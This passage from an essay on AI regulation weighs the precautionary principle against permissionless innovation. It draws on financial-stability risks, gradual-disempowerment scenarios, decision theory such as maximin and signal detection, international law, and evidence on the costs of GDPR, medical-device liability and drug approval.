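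Past crashes suggest that the amount of borrowing strongly affects how much damage a crash does to the economy. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, but the recession was mild, partly because shareholders bore most of the losses. The 2008 crisis was much worse because households had borrowed to buy houses, and banks had borrowed to hold the mortgages. The AI boom has been moving towards the second pattern as companies rely more on debt.

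There are also good reasons to doubt that a bust would be catastrophic. In one week of November 2026, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank of England found that the effects on other markets were limited. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow, and judged British banks well able to absorb losses. The November fall was a real test, but it does not show what would happen if AI revenue disappointed for two years.

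Slower rollout would not obviously prevent a bust. Investors lent this money because they expected customers to adopt AI quickly, so a rule that delayed adoption would reduce AI companies' income and might bring the bust forward. Limits on borrowing and better disclosure of off-balance-sheet commitments would address the danger more directly. This socio-economic risk is serious, but it gives little support to a precautionary rule on the use of AI.

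### Shared suppliers and the November outages

Banks, hospitals and airlines increasingly depend on the same few technology companies. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) found that competition in hardware had increased, but that global providers were taking control of more parts of the AI supply chain. The danger depends on what a provider does for its customers and how fast they could replace it. A bank can manage without its meeting-notes software for a week, but losing its fraud checks for an hour might force it to stop payments.

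Shared suppliers caused widespread failures before AI agents were common. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

Officials and the companies affected found no evidence that several outages in November 2026 were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The outages had looked at first like a larger example. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

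The outages are therefore poor evidence that dependence on a few AI suppliers will bring down many services at once. They give some support to a different concern, that hurried software fixes can break something. AI now finds flaws so quickly that organisations have to install fixes in a hurry. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching, and the Bank of England had warned in July that faster and more frequent patching would increase the risk of disruption.

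Patching also shows why no single organisation can solve the problem. An agency that waits a month to test a fix avoids breaking its own systems, but leaves attackers a month to use the flaw. Each organisation may therefore be right to hurry, even though the public faces more interruptions when they all do.

### The case for stepping in early

Kolt and colleagues argue that this kind of interconnection changes when regulators should act. They treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system, in which many parts interact and small faults can spread and cause large, unpredictable effects. Collingridge's dilemma is more severe in such a system, because damage can spread while regulators gather evidence. Kolt and colleagues compare this with a pandemic, where closing a border helps most before the disease has spread.

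The reply to critics who say precaution costs too much depends on how damage grows. Suppose a regulator suspects a fault in a widely used trading agent. If the fault is real, it has already done $2 million of damage. Pausing the agent now would cost $1 million and prevent further damage. A full investigation would take five days.

| How damage grows if the fault is real | Damage after five days | Pause now if the chance of a real fault is above |
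|---|---|---|
| By $2 million a day | $12 million | 10% |
| Doubles every day | $64 million | 1.6% |

If damage doubles daily, the regulator should act even if about 60 out of 61 alarms turn out to be false. This argument is sound for faults that spread from system to system, such as a security flaw in a widely used agent. It does not justify acting on weak evidence of lower wages or worse exam results, because these do not double daily.

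A pause can itself start a cascade. If the trading agent accounts for half of all purchases of some bond, switching it off would remove half the demand for it. Kolt and colleagues treat the degree of interconnection as the central consideration and leave the thresholds for particular sectors to later work.

### Slow crises that nobody decides to cause

Several researchers worry more about a gradual process than about a market crash, which is at least visible. Each step in such a process seems reasonable, and nobody is responsible for the result.

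Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, and begin with cases in which nobody in particular is. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly cut the value of American shares by about $1 trillion. The example is imperfect because prices recovered within the hour, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

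Their main scenario, the "production web", is fictional. It has four steps:

1. AI spreads through companies because it helps them.
2. Competition pushes managers to hand over more decisions, and automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they are faster.
3. People cannot agree on when to slow down.
4. Automated mines, factories and freight companies eventually supply one another without human workers or customers. They then have no commercial reason to protect people, and may use up land and water that people need.

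The first two steps are plausible extensions of what companies do now. The last is much more doubtful, because shareholders who need clean water could tell their companies to stop polluting it, and courts could enforce the order. In the scenario, boards of directors can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them, and everyone depends on the companies too much to shut them down. That is possible, but it requires both supervision and the law to fail in many countries at once.

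Critch and Russell propose that regulators classify and test algorithms as they do food and drugs. They also propose that an institution monitor computing worldwide and assess whether people could still shut down the automated economy. This monitoring would give the institution extraordinary insight into everyone's affairs, which carries its own risks.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" route to AI catastrophe, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption each do moderate damage. Together they weaken the institutions that a society needs in an emergency, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse. Most writing about AI catastrophe focuses instead on a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

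Kasirzadeh's argument holds only if damage builds up faster than people repair it, and people often do repair it. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made banks hold more capital, and the Bank of England partly credits more recent reforms for markets' ability to absorb the 2026 energy shock. The argument is stronger if AI also weakens elections and public debate, but the evidence for that is mixed so far.

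*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why repair might stop. It broadens Acemoglu's point about strikes, starting from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition will encourage companies and governments to use it, and they will have less reason to respond to what people want. As people lose influence in one area, they will find it harder to resist losing it in others, since rich companies can shape both laws and opinions. Humans could permanently lose control without any AI system rebelling.

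One objection is that people would still own property and vote. Another is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them and help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes and consumer choice may lose their influence when institutions no longer depend on people. They also argue that making each system follow its designer's intentions is not enough. A company whose AI warned it against automating further might still do so for fear of losing to a competitor.

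Oil-rich countries are a partial test of the main premise, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing workers. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. This suggests that dependence on people's work is not the only thing that keeps a government responsive, and that strong institutions may last if they exist before the oil money arrives.

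### What would count against these arguments

Supervisors could test the claim about financial markets fairly easily by comparing the trades of AI-run and human-run portfolios during the next sharp fall in prices. If AI-run portfolios were no more likely to sell at the same time than human-run ones, even when they used the same models, there would be much less reason to fear AI herding. Supervisors would need records of which trades AI agents had made and which models the agents had used.

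The slow scenarios are harder to test because, in them, AI seems beneficial until it is too late to change course. Years of rising incomes would therefore not refute them. But regulators cannot use a theory to decide when to act if it fits good and bad outcomes equally well, so its supporters need to say in advance what they expect to see.

Kulveit and colleagues' premise implies that public policy will follow voters' wishes less closely as governments get less of their revenue from wages and companies need fewer workers, which can be measured. If policy followed voters' wishes just as closely in the most automated countries, that would count against the argument. Regulators can test whether people still have control by having a bank or ministry run for a few days without its AI systems, or overrule them on an important decision. If such exercises kept succeeding as automation increased,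 Critch and Russell's last step would look less likely. A regulator would have a concrete reason to slow further adoption in an institution if its staff could no longer complete them.

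## Is the precautionary principle a workable rule for decisions about AI?

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a slow loss of human control or a collapse of public knowledge. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases, but Sunstein, its best-known critic, argues that the strong versions cannot guide decisions.

### Risks on every side

A strong precautionary principle forbids any step that might do harm until someone has shown that it is safe. Sunstein objects that doing nothing might also do harm. Suppose a health ministry must decide whether hospitals may use AI to read scans. The AI might miss tumours, so the principle forbids using it. But without it, patients might wait months for a diagnosis, so the principle also forbids refusing it. The principle forbids a partial rollout too, since that carries some of both risks.

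Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. They mind losses more than missed gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and think about how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. For example, they are more likely to hear about a clerk who lost a job to software than about a patient whom a delayed drug would have cured, because the patient never finds out.

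These habits can also lead to too little precaution. Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) points out that people sometimes underestimate the expected harm from catastrophic losses. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the paralysis objection that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. These are fair replies for asbestos, where regulators' delay did far more damage than an early ban would have. They are less helpful for AI, where people disagree about whether acting or not acting is more dangerous.

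### What the worst-case rule recommends

One way to make the principle precise is the worst-case rule, or maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a country can adopt AI freely or delay it, with these results in billions of dollars:

| | No disaster | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt freely | 10 | −500 |
| Delay | 6 | −20 |

The worst-case rule favors delay because losing 20 is better than losing 500, and it would do so even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. Expected value depends on the chance of disaster, p. Adoption is worth 10 − 510p and delay 6 − 26p, so delay is better only if p is above about 0.8 percent.

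Now suppose that delay could also lead to disaster. Without AI, researchers might fail to find a treatment for a new disease, and an outbreak would cause a loss of 600. The worst-case rule now requires free adoption, again whatever the probabilities. If the chance of an AI disaster were 5 percent and the chance of the outbreak 0.1 percent, adoption would have an expected value of −15.5 and delay about +4, yet the rule would still require adoption. The result therefore depends on which disasters people think to include.

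A related rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best that the country could have achieved in the same circumstances. It then chooses the option with the smallest possible shortfall. If the country adopts AI and disaster follows, the shortfall is 480, because delay would have limited the loss to 20. The two rules can disagree:

| Worst result of delay | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
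|---|---|---|
| −20 (no outbreak possible) | Delay | Delay |
| −480 | Delay | Adopt |
| −600 | Adopt | Adopt |

Philosophers have defended both rules as the correct reading of the precautionary principle, so a law that only required officials to "apply precaution" would not settle the middle case.

The philosopher Martin Peterson proposes a stricter rule that excludes every option with any chance of an outcome below a fixed limit. If the limit were −400, the rule would exclude both adoption and delay in the last row. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves more generally that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Defenders of the principle can still reject one of the proof's assumptions about rational choice, or apply the principle only in certain situations.

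A decision rule can also give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should assume unfavourable ones. The other is that people may reasonably care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about gaining good ones, even when they know the probabilities. Buchak considers the second a better foundation for precaution. One simple way to apply it is to square the probability of the good outcome, so that a 90 percent chance counts as 81 percent. In the first example, this would lower the chance of disaster needed to justify delay from about 0.8 to 0.4 percent.

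### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the worst-case rule for a narrow set of cases. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats his illustration. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should choose B. Gardiner adapts three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth:

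- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
- the threats are realistic.

A ban on police use of facial recognition at protests comes fairly close to meeting all four conditions. The police would give up a modest benefit, and the feared result is a government that nobody can remove. A long delay of AI across the whole economy does not meet the second, because people care a great deal about higher incomes and better medicine.

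Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions describe only easy decisions. Many different rules would recommend a precaution that costs almost nothing and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so the conditions offer little guidance in hard cases, where precautions are expensive and may fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether Gardiner has found the core of even the familiar cases, and argues that several practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about precaution.

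In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein proposes a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators might do best to eliminate the worst case when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. He later calls the worst-case rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, although attractive under certain conditions, in *Maximin* (2019). One of his concerns is that it would block "miracles", very large benefits whose probability is also low or unknown.

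Sunstein's 2024 article applies this to AI. The worst-case rule becomes problematic if eliminating the worst case is very costly, prevents large benefits or creates new risks of unknown probability. A general delay of AI could have all three effects. Sunstein does not claim to have solved the problem and describes his closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

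### Testing a precaution against its own rule

Steel answers the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by applying the principle to the proposed remedy as well. In his account, a usable version of the principle has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and which remedy to use. His consistency test requires that the same version not also rule out the remedy, and his efficiency test requires regulators to choose the cheapest remedy that passes the first test.

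The version "If AI could conceivably cause mass unemployment, ban its use at work" fails the consistency test because the same reasoning rules out the ban. A ban could conceivably cause mass unemployment too, for instance if exporters lost their customers to countries that used AI.

Regulators can make the precautionary principle consistent by changing the remedy or the standard of evidence. Steel's procedure is to set a safety target first, then find the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the rule consistent. Paying for retraining would pass even under a low standard, because it could not plausibly cause mass unemployment. A ban would pass only under a standard that is met by the evidence that AI causes harm but not by the evidence that the ban does. The employment data so far do not clearly meet such a standard.

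This is a better answer than telling regulators to ignore the side effects of precaution. But if only a catastrophe counts as harm, a remedy that makes everyone slightly poorer for decades can pass the consistency test. The efficiency test would select the cheapest remedy even if it was not worth the cost, so regulators would still need to compare costs and benefits.

### Does precaution conflict with innovation?

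Opponents of precaution have proposed a rival, the innovation principle. An industry group introduced it in Europe in 2013, asking EU institutions to assess and address the effects of any new rule on innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, defended a much stronger version in 2019, under which "speculative concerns" should not hold back the "concrete benefits" of AI.

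The economist Kim Kaivanto argued in 2025 that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. The argument uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. A regulator can make two mistakes, restricting a harmless application or permitting a harmful one. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, the regulator should restrict the application if:

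P(evidence if harmful) / P(evidence if harmless) > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of a needless restriction / cost of a missed harm]

Each cost is how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one. The left side measures how strongly the evidence points to harm. The right side is the threshold, which falls as the probability or cost of harm rises.

Suppose an application has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and a study gives it a single score. Scores for harmless and harmful applications follow two bell curves of equal width. The study's discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, so a higher d′ means a more informative study.

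| Cost of a missed harm, as a multiple of a needless restriction | d′ | Chance of restricting a harmless application | Chance of restricting a harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 1 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 21% | 99.9% |

In the first row, the decision depends on the study, so the regulator should wait for its result. In the second row, a missed harm would be so damaging that the regulator should restrict the application whatever the study finds, which is Kaivanto's weak precautionary principle. In the third row, a needless restriction would do so much more damage than a missed harm that the regulator should permit the application at once, which is the weak innovation principle. The same formula produces both principles, so a regulator can follow both without contradiction.

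Kaivanto finds that the strong forms of the principle do conflict, because they treat some losses as infinitely bad and so allow no trade-offs. The last row of the table shows that a much better study makes it worth looking at the evidence again, even when a missed harm would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction.

But if the evidence is poor, with a d′ of only 0.1, someone who thinks a missed harm is 18 times as bad as a needless restriction should almost always restrict the application, while someone who thinks it is 4.5 times as bad should almost always permit it. People who distrust the science can therefore reach opposite conclusions from fairly similar values, which may help explain why arguments about AI become so polarised.

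The formula has to be applied to one restriction at a time, because a ban, a licence and a limited trial have different costs. The restriction must then pass an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Kaivanto acknowledges that people will dispute the inputs, and thinks the method is unsuitable for general-purpose models because they have too many possible uses for anyone to list the costs. The method suits a program that screens job applicants much better than the language model behind it.

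The compatibility result is convincing, but in this framework the weak precautionary principle is just good cost-benefit analysis for cases where one mistake is far worse than the other. Kaivanto accepts that regulators and scientists who combined probabilities and costs consistently would not need a separate principle. The formula also requires a probability of harm, which is missing in the most worrying cases.

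### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

Some lawyers think governments are already obliged to take precautions. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law requires states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument has three main steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to act against a grave threat.
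2. Human rights law requires states to protect the right to life, as well as to refrain from killing.
3. AI might cause human extinction, so states must regulate its development even though nobody knows how likely this is.

The first step is contested. Legal opinion was divided in the sources Sunstein reviewed in 2003, and the American official John Graham compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. The third step needs a standard for which threats are credible. Druzin and colleagues observe that experts generally agree the risk is not zero, but many threats that governments reasonably ignore also carry some risk. Sunstein's objection applies here too, since a rule that delayed a life-saving medical program would also affect the right to life.

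The argument from the right to life does not directly cover economic harm, since a worker who loses a job or takes a pay cut has not lost that right. The argument is stronger if the harm is severe enough to kill. In 2018, the United Nations Human Rights Committee said that the duty to protect life extends to conditions such as widespread hunger and extreme poverty. A depression that left millions without food could therefore fall under that duty, but a long decline in clerks' wages would not.

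Other treaties are a more natural basis for a duty to prevent socio-economic harm. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the right to work and to an adequate standard of living. However, states that join it agree to achieve these rights progressively, within their available resources, and the United States has never ratified it. A government could plausibly comply by paying generous unemployment benefits while letting firms automate freely. The companion covenant on civil and political rights protects the right to vote in genuine elections, which more directly supports rules against AI that disables elections.

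### Who should have to prove what?

Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, limits the principle to cases of potential ruin. In those cases, he would require whoever proposes a risky activity to prove with near-certainty that it is safe.

The opposite rule, that regulators must prove harm before acting, has its own bias. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, value evidence but warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Risks that are easy to measure meet the standard first. The paper also notes that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s demanded more evidence to delay regulation.

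This history shows that companies can misuse such demands, but that doesn't make the demands wrong in the case of AI. Acting on weak evidence can produce bad rules. For example, a government that saw falling employment among young programmers might restrict coding software, then discover that employers had cut jobs for another reason. The programmers would be no better off, and the rule might be hard to repeal once some firms depended on its protection. The evidence dilemma in the International AI Safety Report of 2026 covers both this danger and the danger of waiting too long.

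Casper and colleagues therefore propose that regulation should first aim to produce evidence. They set out 15 goals for doing this and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States all have substantial room for improvement. People who want strong evidence before any restriction have good reason to support such regulation, because without it the evidence they require may never be collected.

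The burden of proof also affects who looks for harm. A company that must show its product is reasonably safe has a reason to study it, but a company that may sell its product until someone proves harm may prefer not to know the risks. Some legal scholars would divide the burden by requiring regulators to present some evidence of serious harm and companies to supply information about their products.

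Dividing the burden makes particular sense for socio-economic harms. A bank that installs a lending program can test it for bias, but it cannot prove that lending software as a whole will not raise unemployment, because that depends on what other firms do. If each firm had to prove this, no firm could adopt AI. Firms could much more easily meet a requirement to disclose how many tasks the software has taken over, and the disclosures would help regulators study the combined effect.

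### Harms whose probabilities nobody knows

Sunstein's objection defeats the strong form of the principle but not the weak form, which only bars regulators from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Regulators need an approach between the two forms that lets them choose specific measures without exact probabilities, and a rough range is often enough.

Sunstein suggests breakeven analysis, which means working out how large a benefit or how likely a harm would have to be to justify a measure. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and prevents between $150 million and $5 billion of damage, regulators should adopt it even if they know nothing about where in that range the benefit lies. In the first example of adoption and delay, a regulator who knew only that the chance of disaster was between 1 and 10 percent should choose delay, because the whole range is above the breakeven point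 of 0.8 percent. If the range ran from 0.1 to 5 percent, the method would not settle the choice, because the breakeven point would fall inside the range.

A regulator in that position can look for a precaution that gives up less of AI's benefit. Suppose a measure limited the loss in a disaster to 20, as delay does, but yielded 9.5 instead of 6 in normal times. It would be worthwhile at any chance of disaster above about 0.1 percent. Keeping enough trained staff to run a court or a payment system without AI might be such a measure. The public could use the technology while evidence accumulated, and the case for the measure would not depend on agreement about how likely a disaster was.

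Breakeven analysis still assumes that someone has listed the possible outcomes. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) shows that when surprises outside that list are possible, a familiar option can be better than a new one if its advantage in a surprise, multiplied by the weight given to surprises, exceeds the new option's advantage in the known cases. If AI's known advantage were 4 and surprises had a weight of 2 percent, the familiar option's advantage in a surprise would have to be at least 200.

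That argument depends on surprises being mostly harmful. The argument is reasonable for an AI system that could disable elections or payments, because an unexpected failure can do far more harm than an unexpected success can do good. It is much weaker for AI in medical research, where an unexpected result might lead to a cure.

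## What does precaution cost, and who bears the cost?

To use breakeven analysis, a regulator needs to know what a precaution would cost. Few governments have slowed the rollout of AI, so most of the evidence comes from older rules on medical devices, medicines and personal data.

### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the American think tank R Street, wants people to be generally free to develop new AI capabilities without asking a regulator first, which he calls "permissionless innovation". In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that requiring developers to prove their products harmless has hidden drawbacks, including products that never appear, higher prices, fewer jobs and less learning by trial and error. He accepts that some uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, may need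 precaution.

In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, adds that most of the feared harms have not occurred. She and Pethokoukis discuss a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used AI. Howell points out that product liability and other existing laws deal with many harms, and that developers have their own reasons to avoid causing them. Rules written early may also address the wrong danger. For example, the rule that someone with a flag had to walk in front of each car reflected experience with runaway horses, although a car was easier to control.

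The incident count is weak evidence, because such counts miss slow harms like falling wages, and because one very damaging incident could outweigh millions of harmless uses. The argument from existing law is stronger where a victim can identify who caused the harm, as with a faulty car. But regulating through lawsuits after the harm can also be expensive.

### How lawsuits reduced work on medical implants

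In the late 1980s, problems emerged with jaw implants made by Vitek, an American company. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including devices that had nothing to do with the lawsuits.

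Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect by comparing American patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. American firms cut back much more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a general fall in demand for implants probably doesn't explain the drop. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year.

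That figure excludes what patients gained from compensation or safer products, so it is not the net cost of liability. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo think AI could have the same problem, because large companies supply many small firms that might go bankrupt if sued. Suppose an AI developer earns $1 million from a start-up that makes diagnostic software. If there is a 5 percent chance that patients will win $100 million from the developer, its expected loss is $5 million, and it will refuse to supply the start-up even if the software is worth $20 million to patients. The comparison is imperfect, because implants were a small part of the polymer suppliers' business, whereas AI developers depend on selling their models to other firms.

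Liability can also encourage innovation. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo, described by Crotti (2016) in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, found that medical device patents fell by 14 percent in states that limited malpractice liability. Doctors who worry about lawsuits have more reason to buy safer devices. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits seem to lead firms to develop safer products.

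The implant case is a problem for supporters of permissionless innovation, who usually prefer liability after harm to rules set in advance. Suppliers withdrew because they could not predict what courts would make them pay. A clear rule, such as a list of tests to pass, might have cost less.

### Slower approval of medicines

Precaution in regulating medicines can prevent serious harm, but it also has drawbacks. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The United States largely avoided this harm because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence.

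In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half, although economists disagree about how much of the decline the law caused.

Thirty years later, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which shortened approval times. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. By their most pessimistic estimate, drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took about 56,000 years of life. How much harm a precaution does therefore depends partly on how many people the regulator employs.

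This precedent is most relevant to medical AI, which researchers can test on patients much as they test drugs. It is less relevant to AI's effects on wages or elections, because a longer review would reveal little about those effects.

### What Europe's data protection law cost

The closest precedent for regulating AI is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to many of the companies that now build or use AI.

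| Outcome after May 2018 | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital deals for EU technology start-ups | −26% | American start-ups |
| EU deals led by American investors | −21% | American start-ups |
| New Android apps | −47% | The period before GDPR |
| Existing Android apps | About a third withdrawn | The period before GDPR |

The first figure comes from *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), as reported in Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*. The second comes from *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Both may exaggerate the global cost. If an investor moves $1 million from a European start-up to an American one, the gap between the two regions grows by $2 million, although total investment has not changed.

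The app figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's store. Of 650 German developers surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Janßen and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent, not counting any gain in privacy.

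This large loss arises because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Consumers would lose very little if a rule stopped only apps that nobody wanted.

Johnson warns that all such estimates are uncertain. GDPR affected nearly all of Europe at once and many companies elsewhere, so researchers have no clean comparison group. Many companies also did not fully comply, and a stricter version of the law might have cost more.

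The benefits are even harder to measure. Johnson cites a study in which European companies stored 26 percent less data on Microsoft's cloud service in the law's second year, relative to American companies. Apps also became less intrusive, though partly because of an earlier trend. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by the French data protection authority CNIL, estimates that telling people about data breaches has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU since 2018. The estimate covers only one provision of the law and one type of crime.

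Another study that Johnson cites asked Polish students what GDPR's data rights were worth to them, and the answers averaged €6.50 a month. If all 450 million EU residents valued the rights at that amount, they would be worth about €35 billion a year. Students in one country don't represent EU residents well, and people often overstate what they would pay. But the gap between these two estimates shows that nobody can yet say whether GDPR was worth its cost.

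GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, whereas Acemoglu would slow AI only where the harm would be hard to undo. His approach should therefore cost less in total. Requiring approval for every AI application would be much closer to GDPR, or stricter.

### What a delay to AI would forgo

Software development is a good place to look for gains from AI because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not.

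AI tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But software releases rose by only 30 percent, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly, so the fairer comparison is between 140 and 30 percent.

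The rest of the gain disappears because people still have to review, test and improve the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple model with this elasticity and equal weight on both, 140 percent more work from AI raises output by only 23 percent, or by 76 percent if people also do 50 percent more reviewing and testing. Without that extra human work, even unlimited AI would raise output by at most 26 percent.

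App stores also received more new apps, but total downloads did not increase. So for now, consumers would lose much less from a delay in these tools than the coding figures suggest. They would lose more if AI could also do the reviewing and testing.

The gains can be more direct in medicine. In a Swedish trial published in 2025, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women having breast cancer screening to have their scans read either by radiologists with help from AI or by radiologists in the usual way. The radiologists using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44 percent less reading to do.

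For a programme that screens a million women a year, delaying the software by a year would therefore mean missing about 1,400 cancers at that year's screening. Some of these cancers would never have caused illness, and doctors would find others later. Even so, a regulator that had this result would need strong reasons to hold back the software. The trial was itself a precaution, since it tested the software before every clinic adopted it.

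### Small firms, foreign rivals and people without services

Small firms usually pay more for compliance relative to their size. Johnson cites a survey in which 74 percent of small and medium-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on complying with GDPR. A sum of $100,000 is 10 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million, but only 0.01 percent for one that earns $1 billion. Many of the studies he reviews find that GDPR hurt smaller firms more. The market for website tracking and advertising tools also became more concentrated, because websites that dropped some suppliers tended to keep the largest ones. Howell expects the same with AI, where only wealthy companies may be able to afford compliance.

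Governments can reduce this effect by exempting small firms or providing free testing, though an exemption is less suitable when a small firm's product could do great damage. Approval can even help a new company, because a hospital may be more willing to buy diagnostic software from an unknown start-up if a regulator has checked it.

Foreign rivals may gain if investors or companies leave. Jia and colleagues warn that promising European start-ups may move abroad to find funding, but they did not measure whether this happened. American investors joined more European-led deals after GDPR, which offset part of the fall in investment.

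A company cannot avoid a rule on how AI is used in a country by moving abroad. GDPR covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and some of them extended its protections to customers elsewhere. If France kept AI out of its courtrooms, an American supplier would have to obey the same rule as a French one. Firms that compete internationally have more to lose from such rules. A French translation agency that could not use AI would probably lose customers to foreign agencies that could.

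**People who lack services** may lose most from waiting for AI, because they have no good teacher or doctor to rely on in the meantime. World Bank researchers reported in 2025 that pupils in Nigeria who used a chatbot in after-school lessons for six weeks scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on tests than pupils who had no extra lessons. That gain would move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile, though some of it may have come from more time with a teacher.

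The same people may also have the least protection if AI fails. A patient with no doctor nearby cannot easily get a second opinion on a chatbot's wrong diagnosis. This is a reason to test AI where people would use it, but a long general delay would leave such patients with neither a doctor nor a chatbot.

### The cost of waiting: lead in petrol

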